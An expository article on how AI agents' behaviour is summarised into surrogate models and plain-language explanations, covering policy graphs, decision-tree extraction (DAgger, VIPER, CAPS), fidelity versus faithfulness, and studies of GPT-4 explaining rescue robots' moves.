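# Simplified explanations of AI agents and how they are adjusted in plain language

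## What a simplified explanation of an agent is

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information about its surroundings, picks an action, takes in the result and picks again. A simplified explanation of an agent describes what the agent tends to do and why, usually in ordinary words, and is short enough for a person to keep in mind. It leaves out nearly all of the computation behind the behaviour. For example, a person can explain a chess program's sacrifice by the attack it opens up, without knowing the program's code.

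*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers on explaining agents that learn from reward. It sorts them by what they aim to explain: one action in one situation, a particular sequence of actions, or the agent's overall behaviour. Some methods depend on how the agent is built, while others use only what it does, often by fitting a *surrogate model*, a simpler model used in the agent's place to answer questions about it.

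### States, actions and policies

An agent's *state* is the information it has when it picks an action. Its *policy* is the rule, learned or written, for picking an action in each state. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, usually written $\pi(s) = a$, while a stochastic policy gives every action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. A policy can be ten lines of code or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and people mostly need explanations for the networks.

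A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of its input, such as a word or a square on a game board.

A *language-model agent* uses a large language model, a neural network that produces text, to choose its actions. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a definition of agents he heard at a conference held by the AI company Anthropic: "models using tools in a loop". A tool here is a function the model can call, for instance to search the web, run a program or edit a file. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) stress that the language model is only part of the agent, which is the whole system, including its memory and its cycle of action and feedback.

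*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses the older vocabulary of states, actions and policies. The state at step $t$ is a pair, $s_t = (P, h_t)$, where $P$ is the task prompt, or written instruction, and $h_t$ is the history of what the agent has done and received so far. An action is a tool call, a step of written reasoning or a final answer. The policy consists of the language model and the *scaffold*, the surrounding software that composes prompts, directs tool calls and manages memory. An account that describes only the model can therefore credit the model with something the scaffold did.

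Even deciding what counts as one action involves some simplification. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an entire tool call as a single action, although the model produces it a fragment of a word at a time. This is an *abstraction*, a description that treats many detailed situations or actions as one and drops the differences. Other recent work uses much more abstract descriptions. *ATLAS* (2026) condenses the records of language-model agents into compact diagrams of loops and branching points, with a probability on each branch. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) turns an agent's log into a step-by-step report and then into a short narrative for the person using the agent.

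### One move east

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides a small example, a simulated search-and-rescue task after a disaster. Two robots, a medic and an engineer, work in a grid of twenty rooms. Either robot can move to the next room north, south, east or west. Instead of moving, the engineer can clear rubble and the medic can rescue a victim. Rubble doesn't block movement, but there may be a victim under it. Each robot perceives only the room it is in, but the two share their findings instantly, so the state consists of the robots' positions, the rubble and victims discovered so far, and whether each room has been explored.

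The engineer is in room (1, 0), in the northernmost row, and moves east. Why?

Zhang and colleagues wrote several policies for the robots. Under the Search policy, the robots explore every room before they clear any rubble. Under the Rescue policy, they clear rubble as they find it. In this state, the engineer moves east under both policies, which don't differ until the next move. An observer who has seen only this move can't tell which policy the robots are following.

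The observer can still explain the move, and in quite different ways. One is by its aim: the engineer goes east because it is exploring the rooms that nobody has visited yet. (Or: because it is making for some rubble. The aim has to be one or the other, and the move itself doesn't settle it.)

An agent's behavior can also be explained by a decision rule. Zhang and colleagues built a surrogate model by fitting a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to a record of the states the robots met and the actions they took. For any state, a reader can follow the tests from the top of the tree to an action and see the conditions that led to it. For a Search engineer, those conditions are mostly about whether particular rooms have been explored, and for a Rescue engineer they are about where there is rubble.

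The engineers in these tests ran hand-written rules, so they have no activations. If a neural network drove the engineer instead, an explanation by the network's internals might be that a certain group of activations stands for "east next", its values were high, and the layers after it turned those values into the move. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found such groups in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and altering one of them made the network choose a different move in 99.7% of trials. An explanation in terms of a network's internal components and their causal effects on one another is a *mechanistic account*.

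### Marr's levels of analysis

These explanations can be compatible. The neuroscientist David Marr held that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restates these levels for AI. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure or, in a neural network, the weights and units. The paper illustrates the levels with bird flight, for which one can study aerodynamics, different species' patterns of flapping and soaring, or the muscles, bones and feathers.

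The engineer's aim belongs at the computational level, its decision rule at the algorithmic level and its activations at the implementation level, though this mapping is slightly imprecise. Zhang and colleagues also ran robots on a fixed pattern of movement that ignored rubble, victims and unexplored rooms, so any explanation that gave such a robot a goal would be false. The decision tree is only a guess at the algorithm, since it would produce most of the same moves but the engineer may not use it. Neural networks also blur the line between algorithm and implementation, as Ku and colleagues concede. The Sokoban result, for example, describes both a planning procedure and the numbers that carry it.

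The levels are also easy to misapply to a system that learns. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes an earlier analysis that treated a game-playing network's training algorithm as its algorithmic level. The training algorithm explains how the agent acquired its policy, but someone who asks why the engineer went east wants to know about the policy the agent has now.

Marr (1982) argued in *Vision* that some things make sense only at the upper levels of explanation, even when the lower ones are available. Nobody can understand flight by studying only feathers, or the fast Fourier transform, a standard procedure for splitting a signal into its frequencies, by studying the transistors in the computer that runs it. In an earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he had counted four levels and called them "nearly independent".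 The word "nearly" matters because if the levels were wholly independent, an account of the engineer's aims could be complete in its own terms, and no fact about activations could overturn it. Where the lower level does affect behaviour, an account that leaves it out will miss the effect.

Some evidence suggests that the top level alone is enough to predict a lot about how a system behaves. In an analysis reported by Ku and colleagues, McCoy and others started only from the main training objective of language models, which is to predict the next piece of a text. They argued that a system shaped by that objective should do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. As predicted, GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably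 because people write the number 30 more often. The prediction didn't require looking inside the network, but the analysis doesn't show where in the network the count goes wrong or how to repair it.

### What words can adjust

"Adjusting an agent in plain language" can mean two things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

People can adjust the explanation by asking for less detail or for more focus on the rubble. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), the language model GPT-4o receives a detailed planning problem and a plain sentence stating the abstraction's purpose, and has to write a coarser version of the problem that serves that purpose. Something similar would work for the engineer. The engineer goes east in either case, but a site manager who wants to know when the search will be finished needs an explanation in terms of explored rooms,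 while one who is worried about trapped victims needs an explanation that includes the rubble.

They can instead adjust the agent. If its policy is hand-written, someone has to rewrite the rule, because changing "explores first" to "clears rubble first" in the explanation does not change how the agent acts on the grid.

With language-model agents, it is harder to distinguish adjusting an explanation from adjusting the agent's behaviour, because the task prompt is part of the state. Adding the sentence "clear rubble before exploring" to the prompt changes the state, so the action may well change too. Adding the same sentence to the standing instructions that the scaffold includes in every task changes the policy itself. Even a request for an explanation can have an effect, because if a user types "why did you go east?" into the running conversation, the question becomes part of the state in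 which the agent picks its next action. The two kinds of adjustment are still distinct, since a sentence added to an explanation is right or wrong about the agent as it stands, whereas one has to run the agent to find out whether a sentence added to a prompt changes its behaviour.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in one way and bad in another, and the terms for these qualities sound alike. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate them.

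*Fidelity* is an objective measure of how often the surrogate model picks the same action as the agent. The decision tree that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the engineer matched 96.42% of its moves under Rescue but only 82.94% under Search.

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually produced the behaviour. An engineer running Search ignores rubble while there are rooms left to explore, so explaining a move east by rubble two rooms further on would be unfaithful, even if the rubble is there and the move brings the engineer closer to it. The researchers can check faithfulness in this task because they wrote the policy themselves. A trained network has no such written rule to check, and Zhang and colleagues say their method can't guarantee that an explanation reflects the agent's actual decision process.

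*Plausibility* is whether an explanation convinces a person, regardless of whether it is true. Zhang and colleagues interviewed people who had compared explanations of the robots' moves. Some acknowledged that an explanation didn't match the robot's strategy but liked it just as well or better, because it could be right about a robot with a different policy.

High fidelity does not prove faithfulness. Treating it as proof relies on an assumption identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The move east shows how misleading this can be when the comparison covers too few cases, because Search and Rescue both choose that move for different reasons. Comparing more cases helps, since the two policies soon choose different moves. But a surrogate that matched the engineer in every room of every grid might still reach its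 answers in a different way, and counting matching moves would not reveal the difference.

Plausibility is an even worse guide to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it, and suggest that this may be the worst case. Since any explanation simpler than the model loses information and so must be wrong somewhere, they propose asking how faithful it is, and for which inputs, rather than requiring perfect faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and insists that an explanation must be able to fail any check used to test it.

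### Predicting, changing and ruling out

Suppose a person is told only that the engineer explores every room before it clears any rubble. If that sentence is right, it is enough to predict the engineer's next move, which the move east by itself was not. It also helps somewhat if a site manager wants victims out sooner, because it identifies the priority to reverse, though not where in the agent that priority is stored or what else would change with it. Ruling out behavior is harder. The manager may need to be sure that the engineer will never stop to clear rubble while there are rooms left to explore, and a single exception would make that false. A surrogate that chooses a different move from the engineer's one time in six can't provide that assurance, and neither can a sentence based on the surrogate. A simplified explanation of any agent, whether a robot on a grid or a language model with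 access to somebody's files, should therefore be judged by how much a person can predict, change and rule out with that explanation alone.

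## Building a simplified model from observed behaviour

A log of an agent's behaviour lists each state the agent was in and the action it took there. The list is too long to keep in mind, so researchers condense it into a surrogate model. Some count what the agent does in each kind of situation and draw the result as a *policy graph*. Others fit a decision tree to the agent's choices. Trees and graphs are the most common surrogate models. In research up to 2024, Saulières found 17 papers that use trees and nine that use graphs, with far fewer using programs, rules or equations.

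### Counting what the agent does

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) introduced policy graphs so that robots could answer questions from the people working beside them. Hayes and Shah tried the method on hand-written logic, policies learned as tables, and neural networks. It works on all three because it needs only the log of observed behaviour.

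The builder starts by choosing *predicates*, statements that are true or false of any state, such as "there is rubble in view". States that agree on every predicate become one abstract state. This grouping is needed because there are too many detailed states. In the search-and-rescue task, twenty rooms that are each either explored or unexplored allow about a million combinations, even ignoring the rubble and the robots' positions. Most detailed states would appear once or never in a log of a few hundred moves, which is too little data to estimate probabilities well.

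The builder then replaces every state in the log with its abstract state and counts. Write $n(s)$ for the number of times the agent was in abstract state $s$, $n(s,a)$ for the number of times it took action $a$ there, and $n(s,a,s')$ for the number of times $s'$ came next. The estimates are

$$\hat P(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}, \qquad \hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}.$$

The left estimate describes the agent's policy, and the right one how the world responds. The graph has a node for each abstract state and an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ for each action that led from one to the other. Each arrow is labelled with the action and the product of the two estimates, which is the chance that an agent in $s$ takes that action and ends up in $s'$.

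A person can find out when the agent takes an action by looking for the nodes in the graph where that action is likely. They can find out what it will do in a given situation by looking at one node. Finding out why it acts is harder because, as Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, an answer from a plain policy graph can only cite the predicates relevant to the current action, and the graph contains nothing about the agent's goals. Their version lets the person add guesses about those goals, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and computes from the graph how strongly the agent's behaviour supports each guess. They also warn that an agent's choice may depend on earlier states as well as the present one. A graph without a predicate for the relevant history will average the agent's behaviour across different histories.

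### An invented example: 100 decisions

Suppose someone logs 100 decisions by a rescue robot and sorts them into three abstract states. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Abstract state | Decisions | Removes rubble | Explores | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble in view | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| No rubble in view, rooms left | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Nothing left to do | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

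With rubble in view, the estimated probability that the robot removes it is 36/40, or 0.9. If 27 of those 36 removals left the robot with no rubble in view and rooms still to explore, the estimated probability of that result after a removal is 27/36, or 0.75. The probability on the arrow between the two nodes is then 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675.

The simplest way to predict the robot from this graph is to name the commonest action in each abstract state. That is right 36 + 45 + 10 = 91 times, a fidelity of 0.91. (The figure flatters the graph a little, because the same decisions supplied the counts and the test. A fair test needs fresh ones.)

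Merging the top two rows gives a single abstract state, "work remains", with 90 decisions: 49 to explore, 36 to remove rubble and 5 to wait. The graph predicts the most common action, which is to explore, so it is right 49 + 10 = 59 times and its fidelity falls to 0.59.

Besides lowering fidelity, the merged graph hides the rule the robot follows. The robot fairly strictly clears rubble when it sees some and otherwise explores, but the graph has lost the one predicate that could express this. It instead describes a robot that, while there is work to do, explores 54% of the time, clears rubble 40% of the time and occasionally does nothing, which makes its behaviour look erratic. All 36 rubble removals are among the graph's 41 wrong predictions, so a person who relied on it would never expect the robot to clear rubble.

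The inaccuracy comes from which rows were merged, not from having two abstract states rather than three. If the bottom two rows are merged instead, into "no rubble in view", the most common actions are right 36 + 45 = 81 times. That graph is the same size as the bad one but much more accurate, because the distinction it drops matters less to what the robot does.

Even the three-state graph leaves nine decisions unexplained. The robot may act at random one time in ten, or it may walk past rubble only when the medic is too far away to help, in which case the graph lacks a predicate. These counts fit both explanations. To choose between them, someone has to propose the missing predicate, add it to the graph and count again.

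### Choosing the abstract states

People supply the predicates in Hayes and Shah's method, so the predicates are easy to understand, but people may miss one that the agent responds to. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) describes experiments in which an agent worked alongside a program that imitated a human player. When the task required cooperation, the policy graph's explanations became less reliable if its predicates left out information needed to cooperate.

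An algorithm can find the groups instead. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) group states from which the agent goes on to behave similarly, so each node stands for situations the agent treats as interchangeable. These groups reflect the agent's behaviour but may not mean anything to a reader. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a program that divides "sugar high" from "sugar low" at an arbitrary threshold.

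Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries, or CAPS, combines the two approaches. McCalmon and others published a first version in 2022, and Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) extended it in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*. CAPS takes at most 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups them with a clustering algorithm called CLTree. The algorithm scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart, which isolates the regions where real data are dense. Each of these regions becomes an abstract state. Cutting the tree off higher up gives fewer, broader states. CAPS attaches descriptions only after the clustering, using predicates that the user has written, so a badly chosen predicate can make a node hard to understand but can't lower the graph's fidelity.

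CAPS picks the height $l$ at which to cut the tree by minimising

$$\mathcal{V}(C_l) + \frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c \in C_l} H(\Pi(c)) + \lambda\,|C_l|,$$

where $C_l$ is the set of clusters at that height. The term $\mathcal{V}$ measures how badly the graph's transitions predict the future reward the agent expects. $H(\Pi(c))$ is the entropy of the actions in cluster $c$, a measure of how mixed they are, which is zero if the agent always does the same thing there. The last term is a penalty for size, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy it is.

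The invented robot shows a weakness in the entropy term. The average entropy is 0.31 bits for the three-state graph, 0.62 for the bad merger and 0.64 for the good one, so by this term alone the bad merger, with a fidelity of 0.59, looks slightly better than the good one, with 0.81. This happens because the formula weights every cluster equally, so "nothing left to do", with ten perfectly predictable decisions, counts as much as "work remains", with ninety. Weighting each cluster by its number of decisions would rank the two mergers correctly. CAPS may seldom make this mistake, because it compares cuts of a single tree and also uses the term $\mathcal{V}$, but the example is a reason to check fidelity as well as the optimiser's score.

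Mixed nodes also occur in practice. In one node of the CAPS graph for a program that plays blackjack, the program has 16 or less and always takes another card. In two others, where the dealer's card is strong and the program has less than 19, it mostly stops but sometimes takes a card. The program may vary its play on the same hand, or these nodes may group hands that it plays differently.

Besides states and actions, CAPS requires the agent's own estimates of future reward and, for agents that choose at random, the probabilities they assign to their actions. A developer has this information, but someone watching another company's robot does not and would have to use the plain policy graph instead.

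Liu and colleagues tested whether CAPS graphs help people, using a simulated car that has to get out of a valley. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the right-hand slope, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. They showed 163 online workers a picture of the car and asked them to predict the agent's next action. Most also had to find the matching node in a graph. Without a graph, 3% predicted the action correctly, well below the one in three expected from guessing among three actions, presumably because most people expect the car to head for the flag. With a CAPS graph, 70% got both the node and the action right, compared with 16% for an earlier type of graph illustrated with pictures and 3% for one made by Topin and Veloso's method.

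That comparison is harder to interpret than it looks, because only the CAPS graph had descriptions in words. The workers mainly struggled to find the right node. With CAPS, 78% found it, and 89% of those then chose the right action, whereas only one of the 39 people with a Topin and Veloso graph found it. The study is good evidence that people need words on the nodes, but much weaker evidence on whether CAPS draws the boundaries between nodes in better places.

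### Fitting a tree to the agent's choices

A decision tree can be built without defining the abstract states in advance. The fitting algorithm looks for the yes-or-no tests that best separate one action from another, and each endpoint of the tree is in effect an abstract state with an action attached.

The straightforward way to fit the tree is to train it on the log to predict the agent's action in each state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this goes wrong because the log contains only states that the agent reached. Suppose the tree takes control of the engineer robot and, because of one bad test, sends it west where the agent would have gone east. The robot may now be in a combination of position and explored rooms that never occurs in the log. The tree has no example to follow there,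 so it is likely to make another mistake and take the robot even further from the states in the log.

Such errors compound. If the tree errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the agent visits, the expected number of mistakes over a run of $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. With one error per thousand states and a run of 100 steps, that bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors had no effect on later steps. Ross and colleagues show that mistakes do grow this quickly in some problems.

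Their remedy is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Its objective is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right].$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration, such as all trees up to a certain size, and $\ell(s,\pi)$ is the loss in state $s$, for instance 1 if the tree's action differs from the agent's and 0 if it matches. The distribution $d_\pi$ covers the states that come up when the tree is in control. Ordinary imitation instead minimises the same loss over $d_{\pi^*}$, the distribution of states that come up when the agent is in control.

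Nobody can compute $d_\pi$ before the tree exists, so DAgger approaches it in rounds:

1. Run the agent, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Let the tree choose the actions, and record the states it gets into.
3. Look up what the agent would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these new pairs to the old ones and fit a fresh tree to everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the tree that does best on held-out data.

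The data then include the results of the tree's own mistakes and how the agent recovers from them. Ross and colleagues prove that, for suitable learners and enough rounds, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. The proof doesn't cover decision trees, because their loss function isn't convex, but DAgger tends to work with them.

One might object that an explanation never has to drive the robot. If the tree's only job is to account for moves the agent actually made, the agent's own states are the right ones to fit. But people also ask counterfactual questions, about what the engineer would have done had it found itself in the western rooms, and for those the tree needs examples from outside the agent's usual path. (Even with them, a surrogate can fail badly out of distribution.)

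Step 3, however, requires an agent that can be queried for its action in any state, so recordings are not enough. Zhang and colleagues used DAgger to fit their search-and-rescue trees before a language model turned the results into prose. They describe their method as needing only observed states and actions. It doesn't require looking inside the agent, but it can't be carried out with existing logs alone.

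### Fidelity against size

A bigger surrogate can match the agent more closely but is harder to follow. How closely a surrogate of a given size matches also depends on the agent. Zhang and colleagues' trees matched Rescue much better than Search.

Liu and colleagues measured the fidelity of graphs over about 2,000 simulated steps in each of five small tasks, averaging over ten graphs. CAPS matched or beat two older methods in four of the tasks. It did worse in Cliffworld, a simple grid task, where Topin and Veloso's method could in effect memorise the action for each state and so lose no fidelity. Liu and colleagues had chosen to favour a concise graph over a perfect fit. Memorising is also not an option in larger tasks, where they note that Topin and Veloso's method quickly produces graphs that are too large.

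The best-known attempt to shrink trees is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. DAgger in its basic form treats every disagreement with the agent as equally serious, and so a tree may spend many of its tests on choices that hardly matter. VIPER weights each state by

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_a Q^{*}(s,a),$$

where $V^{*}(s)$ is the reward the agent can expect from $s$ onwards and $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the reward if it first takes action $a$. The difference is what the worst possible action would cost. States with a large difference appear more often in the data, and the tree concentrates on getting them right. Bastani and colleagues obtained trees about a tenth the size of DAgger's, with fewer than 1,000 nodes, that scored perfectly on the video game Pong, on a toy version of it and on balancing a pole on a moving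 cart. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even these trees are larger than they need to be for their performance.

Bastani and colleagues also construct a small artificial task in which fidelity alone would rank two policies in the wrong order. The first disagrees with the agent on a share of moves that shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, yet it earns nothing because it goes wrong at the one decisive move. The second disagrees on a substantial share of moves but earns nearly the full reward.

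Gimenez-Abalos proposes catching this by letting the surrogate act in the agent's place and comparing how well the two perform. The merged graph of the rescue robot would fail this test because, if it always took the most common action, it would never clear any rubble. But equal performance is weaker evidence than he suggests, since two robots can rescue the same number of victims in the same time by following different rules.

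Whether a tree of under 1,000 nodes is small enough to understand depends on whether the reader wants to understand a single move or the whole policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, think that deep VIPER trees are not small enough, because a person can't work through the computation that leads to an action. A balanced tree of 1,000 nodes has about 500 endpoints, but reaching any one of them takes only about nine tests, so the explanation of a single move can be short even when the whole policy is too much to take in. Some researchers shorten trees by letting each test combine several features into a weighted sum, which reduces the number of tests but makes each one harder to put into words.

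A tree's size matters less if a computer does the checking. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to search for starting positions from which their tree could lose at toy Pong, and it found one. After lengthening the paddle slightly, they could prove that the tree never loses. A fidelity score can't give this assurance. However, the proof applies only to the tree, not to the network it imitates, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree in place of the network.

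### Images and free text

The methods so far assume that each state is described by a short list of meaningful facts, which isn't the case when the agent sees images. Two frames of a game are rarely identical, so few states recur often enough to count, and a reader learns nothing from a test on the brightness of one pixel. Bastani and colleagues' tree for Pong used a symbolic description of the game instead of the screen image, a limitation they consider reasonable for safety-critical systems.

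The usual solution is to convert the image into objects first. In one method that Saulières describes, a program extracts the characters and items on the screen with their coordinates, and the tree tests those. Kohler and colleagues note that other systems use a neural network to find the objects. The explanation then depends on a second network being right, and if that network fails to detect something the agent reacts to, further fitting cannot recover it.

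Policy graphs are harder to build for language-model agents. Such an agent's history is part of its state, so it is never in exactly the same state twice in a run, and its actions are often free text. Before anyone can count them, a person or another language model has to sort the states into kinds such as "the tests are failing" and the actions into kinds such as "edits the file". This again means choosing predicates, but now it takes judgement to decide whether each one holds. Whether there is rubble in a room is a fact in the simulator, but deciding whether an agent has "understood the error message" requires interpretation. A policy graph built on such labels can have a precise probability on every arrow and still be based on counts of the wrong things.

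## Putting the simplified model into words

Few people can read a policy graph or a decision tree without practice, so someone has to turn it into sentences. The simplest tool is a *sentence template*, a fixed sentence with gaps that a program fills from the surrogate model. Hayes and Shah's robots answered questions this way. For the invented robot with 100 logged decisions, the template "The robot [action] when [condition]" gives "The robot removes rubble when there is rubble in view". Another gap could hold the probability, 90%.

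A template adds nothing to the surrogate, so if the sentence is wrong, a person can trace the error to the surrogate or one of its predicates. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a system that stays close to this approach. It lists the state conditions relevant to each action, uses a language model to interpret the user's question, and scores the explanations by how well they represent the recorded data and the task.

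Templates work badly when there are many conditions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, templates turn one move by the engineer robot, east from room (0, 2) to room (1, 2), into 32 sentences such as "engineer is not in room (3, 0)". Only two mention a room that contains rubble, and none gives the engineer's aim.

### From a decision path to an explanation

Zhang and colleagues pass this list to a language model, which has to explain the move from it. They start with a decision tree that imitates the robot's policy, and then go through these steps:

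1. Follow the tree's tests from the top to an endpoint for the state in question. The tests and their results are the *decision path*.
2. Turn each result into a sentence with a template.
3. Put the sentences and the robot's action into a prompt, together with a description of the task, a note on what the sentences mean and three worked examples by a human expert.
4. Have the language model write the explanation.

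If the tree picks a different action from the robot, the system gives no explanation. For an engineer running Search, this leaves about one move in six unexplained.

For the move with 32 sentences, the expert wrote that the engineer seemed to be looking for rubble and might be heading for room (2, 2) to remove some. The expert didn't know which policy the robot was running, and there was also rubble further east in room (3, 4), so even this short explanation contains a guess about the destination.

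The prompt has to correct some of the language model's assumptions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reversed the grid's north and south, and their explanations treated rubble as an obstacle to movement. The prompt also includes a warning that the robot's actions may not be optimal.

An expert checked GPT-4's explanations by hand, 20 for each kind of state, half about the engineer and half about the medic. In a "long-term" state, the robot is heading for a goal it won't reach in the next step. In a "short-term" state, it is about to reach the goal. In an "ambiguous" state, the robot's move fits both Search and Rescue, as when the engineer moves east from room (1, 0). The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4 could predict the robot's next action from its own explanation.

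| Policy and state | Strategy | Kind of goal | Exact goal | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, long-term | 90% | 75% | 25% | 95% |
| Search, short-term | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 80% | 35% | 90% |
| Rescue, long-term | 70% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Rescue, short-term | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In ambiguous states under Search, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 18 of 20 cases when given the decision path, but in none when given a sample of the robot's states and actions instead. With the same kind of sample under Rescue, it was right 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 defaults to Rescue whenever a move fits both policies, presumably because one would expect a rescue robot to clear rubble and save victims. A decision path full of tests for unexplored rooms is strong enough evidence to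 override that default.

Some of the gap may come from the format. GPT-4 received the decision path as sentences but the sampled states as rows of ones and zeros, because written-out states would have taken up too much of the prompt. But if GPT-4 simply couldn't read the rows, the Rescue explanations should have suffered just as badly, so the default probably explains most of the gap.

### Why the goal and the next move go wrong

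Under Search, GPT-4 usually identified that the robot was exploring but often named the wrong room. The expert accepted a goal only if it matched where the robot went. The errors probably occurred because the tree learned to copy single moves. Its path contains enough tests to choose "east", but "east" is the right move for several unexplored rooms. The table's figures fit this explanation. Accuracy on the exact goal rises to 70% when the robot is about to reach its goal. It is also higher under Rescue, perhaps because there are fewer rooms with rubble than unexplored rooms.

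Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for the 40% for next actions, which is that the path covers only the current decision. If the engineer is removing rubble, the tests that led to that action contain little information about where it will go afterwards. GPT-4 predicted 75% of next actions correctly from explanations based on sampled states and actions, which cover more of the robot's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest addressing this by adding the full current state to the prompt.

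GPT-4's predictions and explanations also differed in accuracy for the robots that follow a fixed pattern of movement (the Fixed policy). From sampled behaviour, it predicted the next action in 65% of cases, because the samples showed the robot moving north and south, but it never gave the right reason for the movement. With the decision path, it recognised the strategy in 80% of cases but predicted the next action in only 40%.

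Zhang and colleagues also tried the method with three other language models and on two other tasks, the video game Pac-Man and a grid game in which the agent has to reach a red ball. GPT-4o ranked the explanations by comparing them with correct ones that a program had generated from the agents' rules. In most comparisons, explanations based on decision paths ranked first most often. In Pac-Man, however, GPT-4's explanations ranked first for correctness more often when it had no information about the agent's past behaviour (40% against 32%).

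A language model can also introduce errors that a template can't, such as a *confabulation*, a specific made-up claim that reads like the rest of the explanation. GPT-4 produced far fewer confabulations when it was given the decision path than when it wasn't. Giving it sampled states and actions sometimes led to more confabulations than giving it no behavioural information, apparently because it wrote more cautiously when it had less information.

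### What readers got from the explanations

Zhang and colleagues showed 29 people, mostly university students, animations of the robots and asked them to predict the next move. The participants then read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation came from GPT-4 given the decision path, GPT-4 given sampled behaviour, the template alone or a human expert.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of a correct prediction are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another. If someone is right half the time, an odds ratio of 14 would raise that to about 93%.

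The paper reports odds ratios of 14.15, 18.14 and 4.01 in favour of path-based explanations, but its main text and its appendix assign them to different comparisons:

| Path-based explanation compared with | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.01 | 14.15 |
| Explanation from sampled behaviour | 14.15 | 18.14 |
| Template alone | 18.14 | 4.01 |

The appendix is more likely to be right. There were about four times as many predictions without an explanation as with any one kind, so the comparison with no explanation should give the most precise estimate, and 14.15 has the smallest standard error. All three differences are statistically significant on either reading, but their sizes are very uncertain: the standard error for 18.14 implies a 95% interval from about 5 to about 61.

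People predicted about as well from path-based explanations as from the expert's. This comparison depends on only 16 pairs of predictions in which one was right and the other wrong, too few to show that the two kinds of explanation are equally good. Participants preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones, and the path-based ones to bare templates. They did not significantly prefer path-based explanations to those from sampled behaviour, which had helped them less.

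Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark false information and bad reasoning. The marks were not significantly related to the actual confabulations, and the researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect them. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest ability, but it doesn't support relying on readers to catch errors.

An example from the participants' instructions shows why they might miss a false explanation. The explanation says that the medic moves west to rescue a victim in room (1, 4). The victim is there, and west is the right direction, but the medic then walks straight past the victim. Someone who reads the explanation before seeing the later moves can't know that it is false.

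Yang et al. (2026), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train a language model specifically to explain agents, using a reward that comes from a learned model of human judgements about explanations. Evaluators predicted agents' decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those of models trained by more standard methods. Prediction accuracy is a sensible test of an explanation, but the Fixed robots show the risk of relying on it alone.

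### Putting questions to a simulator

When several agents react to one another, one agent may act because of something another did. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AXIS for such cases. In AXIS, a language model queries a simulator about counterfactual scenarios and receives the results before it generates an explanation.

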